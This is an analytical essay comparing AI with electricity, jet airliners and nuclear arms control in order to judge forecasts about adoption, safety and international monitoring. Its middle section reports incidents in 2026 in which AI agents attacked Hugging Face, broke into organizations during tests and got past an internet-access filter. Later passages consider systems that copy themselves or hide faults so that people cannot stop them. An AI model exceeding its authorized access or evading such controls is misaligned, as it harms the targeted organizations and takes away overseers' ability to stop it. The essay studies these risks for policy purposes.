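To support Hinton's forecast, the evidence would have to show that AI systems keep caring about people as they become more capable. Developers could train a series of increasingly capable systems by the same method, give each an opportunity to weaken its own concern for people, and see whether any took it. Even if none did, there would still be doubt about a system that could recognize the test.

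The forecast also depends on what developers do. Suppose ten companies build such systems and each has an independent 90% chance of getting the care right. The probability that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. Hinton answers that the caring systems would keep a rogue one under control, as relatives may step in when a mother mistreats her child. Fewer companies would then have to succeed, but the caring systems, like the relatives, could help only if they found out in time and were strong enough to intervene.

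## Electricity, aircraft and nuclear weapons as analogies for AI

While the comparisons with gorillas and infants are about systems more intelligent than people, those with older technologies are usually about whether companies, engineers and governments will adapt to AI in time. Electricity took decades to change industry, so AI may too. Engineers learned from crashes how to make jet airliners safe, so they may also learn from AI's failures. Rival states found ways to check one another's nuclear weapons, so they may find ways to check one another's AI.

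### Electricity and the reorganization of work

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI "normal" to reject the picture of it as something like a separate species. They don't mean that it will be unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. In a set of slides with the same title, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold over decades.

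Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them. Invention can be fast while adoption is slow, as it was with electricity. When Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, a factory's steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power to each machine. Many owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor, kept the shaft, and gained little. They gained much more once every machine had its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. But that often required a new building and workers with new skills. In 1900 electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and didn't supply half until about 1920.

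According to You On AI Field Guide's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the delay to the factory floor, the supply chain and the labour market all having to change at once. This is a causal predictive association, and it suggests three critical factors:

- Users gain most only after they reorganize their work around the technology.
- Reorganizing requires other investments, in equipment and skills, that take years.
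- Where mistakes are dangerous, people demand evidence of safety first.

All three have counterparts in at least some uses of AI, so the argument passes the overlap test. For example, a hospital that wants AI to read scans has to decide who checks the results, retrain its staff and satisfy a regulator.

Electricity needed cables to every building, whereas AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own. This difference would be a critical disanalogy if the lack of cables had caused the delay. But many factories that already had electric motors kept their old shafts for years, so the lack of cables was only part of the cause.

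A more serious difference is that an AI system may be able to help with its own adoption, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. The AI system could, for example, write the software that connects it to a firm's records. That would shorten the delay, though probably not the time spent persuading a regulator or agreeing on who is liable for mistakes.

### What the adoption figures measure

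Different measures of adoption seem to favour different sides:

| Measure | Figures | Which side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| People using ChatGPT each week | about 800 million in October 2025, less than three years after its release | fast adoption |
| US firms using AI, from a Census Bureau survey | about 18% in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026 | slower adoption |
| Code per engineer at Anthropic | eight times as much per day in spring 2026 as two years earlier | fast adoption, in one kind of firm |

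The Census figures come closest to what Narayanan and Kapoor predict. If the share of firms using AI keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 80% in about ten years. But new technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the odds s/(1 − s) grow at a constant rate, where s is the share of users. The odds for AI rose from 0.18/0.82 to 0.22/0.78, about 28%, in eight months. At that rate the share would reach 80% in about seven years, though rounding in the two percentages could alone change this estimate to anything from under six years to over nine.

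AI is spreading faster than electricity did when both are fitted to the same kind of curve. The odds of AI use are growing by roughly 45% a year, while the odds for electric power in American factories grew by about 16% a year between 1900 and 1920. But this comparison is biased in AI's favor because the survey counts a firm as a user even if it uses AI in only one part of its business, whereas a factory with a single small motor added almost nothing to electricity's share of power. Counting only firms that have reorganized their work around AI would test the analogy more fairly and would give a lower figure.

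According to daily.dev's summary, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor have since replied to the point about ChatGPT's rapid growth that people can get access to a tool instantly but take much longer to integrate it into their work. This is a good reply to arguments based on the number of weekly users, which includes people who only ask for recipes. But an advocate could also use it to dismiss any sign of fast adoption, so the advocate should say in advance what would count as integration, such as hospitals letting AI change a prescription without a doctor's approval.

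The figure for Anthropic's engineers is harder to dismiss. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) also reports that AI models write 80% of the company's code, so the company has clearly changed how it works. This is an easy case for adoption, because programmers can test code with little effort and Anthropic didn't need a regulator's permission, so it tells us little about adoption in hospitals. However, Anthropic uses the code to develop AI, so fast adoption there may bring more capable systems sooner, even if other firms are slow to use them.

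The electricity analogy therefore makes it plausible that AI will take many years to transform most workplaces. People often draw the broader conclusion that society has time to prepare for AI's dangers. Narayanan comes close to this in his slides, where he answers a question about catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."

The electricity analogy doesn't support the broader conclusion, because AI can harm people who haven't adopted it. A distant power station posed little danger to a factory without electricity. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, and the attack didn't depend on whether any hospital or factory had reorganized its work.

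Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some effects of AI come quickly. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* mentions AI companions and "AI psychosis", in which chatbots seem to feed users' delusions, as effects that surprised most observers. Neither required workplaces to change first. The guide also notes that AI has not manipulated elections in the way many people predicted. Both points suggest preparing for a range of harms instead of relying on a forecast of which will come first. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want policymakers to improve society's resilience.

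### Jet airliners and learning from failure

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, compares AI safety with engineering jet aircraft. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he discusses the fear that a slightly flawed superintelligent system would escape human control as soon as someone turned it on. He says this is like imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it and fly it across the ocean without testing it. He says airliners became safe through decades of fine tuning.

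*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes LeCun stating the conclusion more clearly. He expects people to make AI safe by "iterative refinement", as they did with cars and aeroplanes, and thinks that mistakes may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity. He has not changed his mind since. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports on an interview that also covered that year's incidents with rogue AI agents. Later in October 2026, LeCun said in Seoul that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, reports that he added that AI improves gradually in many fields, so an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear.

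The first jet airliner, the British Comet, shows how refinement worked. In January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near Elba. The airline grounded its fleet, engineers made dozens of changes, and flights resumed in March. In April another Comet broke up near Naples, and the British government withdrew the aircraft's certificate. Investigators put a whole fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure to simulate repeated flights until the metal cracked. A redesigned Comet began crossing the Atlantic in 1958.

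This history suggests three critical factors:

- Failures were contained. A crash killed the people on board, but everyone else survived to learn from it.
- Failures were visible. Nobody could miss a crash, and it left wreckage to study.
- Engineers could correct a fault before they built the next design.

TIME's editors wrote in a note to the interview that thousands of passengers died while aviation was becoming safe. These deaths show how much harm a failure can cause and still count as contained, but they don't refute LeCun, who accepts that mistakes hurt people.

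### The incidents and pauses of 2026

The events of 2026 test all three factors. OpenAI's agents were not contained, since they got into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. But both companies could still switch their models off, so the damage was limited in the sense relevant to LeCun's argument.

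The AI failures were much less visible than a plane crash, which an airline would know about without being told by another company. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic's incidents went back to April, about three months before the company disclosed them.

The evidence on correction is the most interesting. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported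 that month that OpenAI stopped the training run and announced a much wider pause. A few days later, Reuters reported that the company had also shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

The sequence is similar to what happened with the Comet:

| Stage | Comet, 1954 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | crash in January | attack on Hugging Face in July |
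| First response | the airline grounds its fleet | the company pauses some training |
| Return | flights resume in March | the delayed run starts in late August |
| Second failure | crash in April | an agent gets past a filter in September |
| Second response | the government withdraws the certificate | the company widens the pause and shelves a model |

This gives LeCun some support. Both companies stopped work that was valuable to them, and OpenAI held back its next model because of faults it had found. It is also normal in engineering for a first fix to fail, as happened with the Comet.

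The Comet investigators, however, found the cause by reproducing the failure in a tank, whereas it is not clear that OpenAI's two incidents had the same cause. Until researchers can reproduce such behaviour and show which changes to the training remove it, a pause gives them time to make a correction, but they won't know what to correct.

The other difference is who had the power to stop. After the second crash, the British government grounded the Comet and did not need the airline's agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to pause and could decide when to resume. In September 2026 six American technology companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, but Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that nothing in it legally compels them to change their behaviour.

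Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes this power central to his version of the analogy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares today's AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and calls for an equivalent of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed. LeCun and Amodei both argue from airliners, which needed engineers and a regulator, but LeCun emphasizes the engineers and Amodei the regulator.

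Whether refinement is fast enough also depends on how quickly the technology changes. LeCun is right that gradual progress helps, because developers can then learn from one system's failures before building the next. But whether progress counts as gradual depends on how long it takes to correct a fault. Correcting the Comet took about four and a half years. Goldstein reports Anthropic's claim that the length of the tasks its models can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. If that continued for four and a half years, the tasks would become more than 8,000 times as long. The trend may well not last, but if an AI developer took that long to correct a fault, the system would no longer be in use.

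The aircraft analogy makes it plausible that developers can correct the failures of systems they can stop. LeCun's claim about extinction is broader because it covers systems that might prevent people from stopping them. A crashed aeroplane cannot copy itself or hide the cause of the crash. If an AI system could do both, the first two critical factors would fail, and experience with aircraft would be no guide to whether people would get a second chance. LeCun thinks engineers can avoid this by building in objectives that a system must obey. That may be right, but the evidence would have to come from tests of such systems, because aircraft have no objectives.

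Amodei seems to recognize this limit. He thinks the most powerful AI systems may soon look less like aeroplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and that they might then need stricter controls.

### From nuclear verification to AI training

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, uses the history of nuclear arms control to work out how the United States and China could monitor each other's AI. He imagines an agreement under which each country must declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation, and must let a joint technical body monitor it. The agreement would let both countries keep developing AI while preventing either from surprising the other.

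Daley thinks such an agreement is worth designing because training a leading model requires a large, visible installation that uses a great deal of power. His argument depends on features of nuclear weapons that made them possible to control. Bombs need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to get. The plants that produce these materials and the silos that hold missiles are large and difficult to hide. And only a few states had to agree. Whether these features have counterparts depends on which part of AI we consider:

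| Nuclear weapons | AI chips | Software | Private firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | few companies can make the most advanced chips | none, because copying is almost free | leading developers need huge numbers of chips |
| Detectable facilities | data centres are visible, but what they compute is not | a trained model fits on a small drive | purchases leave records, but training methods are secret |
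| Few states | a handful of countries control the supply | anyone with the files and enough chips can run a model | few firms lead, but governments have to bind them by law |

Writers disagree about whether chips are scarce in the way the nuclear analogy requires. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compares advanced chips with enriched uranium because neither a large language model nor a bomb can be built without its physical inputs. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* denies that AI has any equivalent of these materials, although it accepts that computing power comes closest. The disagreement is partly about how to state the critical factor, since chips meet it if it is defined as "an input that only a few suppliers can provide" but not if it is defined as "a rare mineral".

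The second version is better because it explains why scarcity helped. Inspectors could keep track of uranium because few plants could enrich it. The supply of advanced chips is at least as concentrated. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print them, and it depends on a single German company for the mirrors. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* reports that shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

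The Mint article is by members of a group that wants to use this bottleneck to halt the training of new leading models for a decade or more. Factories would make only chips that can run existing models but not train new ones. William Fithian, a statistician in the group, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. He thinks a country would find it very hard to disguise such training as another use of the chips.

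But the number of chips needed can fall, whereas better technology cannot keep reducing the amount of uranium a bomb needs. If better training methods halved the computation required for a given model every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 after five years and about 100 after ten. The group accepts that the length of a pause would depend on how fast training becomes more efficient. Daley adds that developers can improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers, which requires no new training run.

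The ease of copying creates a critical disanalogy between finished models and nuclear weapons. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. A thief can copy it and leave the original in place, whereas stealing a bomb's uranium leaves the owner without it. Nuclear arms control therefore gives no reason to expect that states could track trained models. Daley insists that monitors must detect a forbidden training run before it finishes, because they can't recover a model once someone has copied it.

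### Seeing the building and seeing the work

In a June 2026 report quoted by Goldstein, Anthropic says that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". This is consistent with Fithian's claim, which is about something different. A satellite can photograph a data centre with 100,000 chips, but it can't show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. An observer who sees a silo learns most of what they need to know.

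Daley places AI between missiles and biological weapons, which are much harder to monitor than missiles. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, so an inspector has to look closely at legitimate work. Partly for this reason, the Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent inspection system. If data centres resemble fermenters more than missile silos in this respect, biological weapons would be the better source for the analogy, but they would offer less hope that AI can be monitored.

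Close monitoring can also expose secrets. To check a training run, monitors may need to know how many chips a data centre has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. The same information could show a rival how a company trains its best models or which sites do military work. Daley describes a loop in which a country that fears spying releases less information, the other side becomes less certain and demands more access, and the fear of spying grows. Better AI tools can make this worse because they help spies draw conclusions from harmless-looking data, even as they help monitors find cheating. He suggests designing the monitoring to reveal as little as possible beyond whether a country has complied, but he admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

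Even with good instruments, governments would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither country derived its number from seismology. The negotiations for a complete ban failed, and the treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to distinguish from earthquakes.

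Two other objections are weaker than they look. The first is that AI has too many uses to count as a weapon. NIPP (2026) calls it a category error to treat a general-purpose technology as something that states can count and cap. But uranium also fuels power stations, and international inspectors visit civilian plants to check that none of it goes into bombs. The number of civilian uses matters mainly because a cap on AI would hold back more of them, so the objection is much stronger against limiting AI in general than against requiring a declaration before the largest training runs.

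The other objection is that private firms build AI, whereas states build nuclear weapons. But private companies run most American nuclear power stations, under licences the government can withdraw. Private ownership is therefore not a critical difference as long as a government is willing to bind the firms by law. The White House accord does not legally bind them.

### Whether the two countries want an agreement

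The most doubtful factor, which the usual list leaves out, is that arms control also needed rivals who each preferred an agreement to an unlimited race. By the time the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles, each could destroy the other, and a few more missiles would not have changed that. A lead in AI might be worth much more. If it let one country stay ahead permanently, that country would have little reason to give its rival warning. Daley assumes that both sides want such warning and says he has not shown that they do.

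The evidence so far is mixed. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) says this is not arms control, because it has no means of verification or enforcement. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) compares the channel with the hotline of 1963, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident was. The United States and China have no shared definition of an AI incident. Leaders of 20 other countries and the European Union have called for the United Nations to consider a body that could verify compliance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but neither the United States nor China signed the call.

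Nuclear history thus makes it plausible that states could monitor very large training runs if they wanted to. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reached a similar conclusion, provided that states make certain preparations first. This does not imply that states could control AI as a whole, or that they will agree to try. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers whose authors consider traditional arms control unsuitable for artificial general intelligence, a view compatible with the narrower conclusion about monitoring.

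The narrower conclusion still supports work that governments can begin before they agree on anything else. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the negotiators of the 1996 test-ban treaty later used much of the group's work. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, likewise advises preparing the technical work on AI now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. Daley thinks two decades is too long for AI, and proposes short trials in which chip makers, laboratories and security agencies find out what a monitoring system can detect, what sensitive information it exposes, and how quickly it gives warning.
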